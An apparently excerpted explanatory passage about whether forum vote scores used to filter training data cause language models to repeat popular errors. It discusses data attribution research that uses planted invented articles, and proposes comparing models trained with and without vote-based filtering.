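To connect the error to votes, a researcher would also need to know whether the post was included in the training text because of its score. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the origins of training data, points out that tracing an output may be impossible when the sources are proprietary. Even a researcher with the full text could miss the role of votes if a quality filter admitted a page that nobody had voted on because it resembled popular answers. Votes on those answers would have contributed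 to the error, but the page would have no record of them.

Researchers who study data attribution try to identify the training documents behind a model's answer. They often have to plant documents to know which ones are correct. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models further on invented encyclopedia articles, then asked them questions about the articles. An attribution method had to rank the articles by how likely each was to support the model's answer, and avoid decoys. Because the facts were made up, the models could not have learned them anywhere else. A model could have learned a popular misconception from many documents, so researchers cannot be as certain of its source.

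Finding the documents would not show what effect the votes had. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by how much they help with decisions about training data. For a developer deciding whether to filter by votes, the relevant comparison is between a model trained on text chosen by votes and one trained on the same amount of text chosen without them. Asking both models about errors known to be popular on forums would show whether the filter made a model more likely to repeat them, even if nobody could identify the posts responsible.
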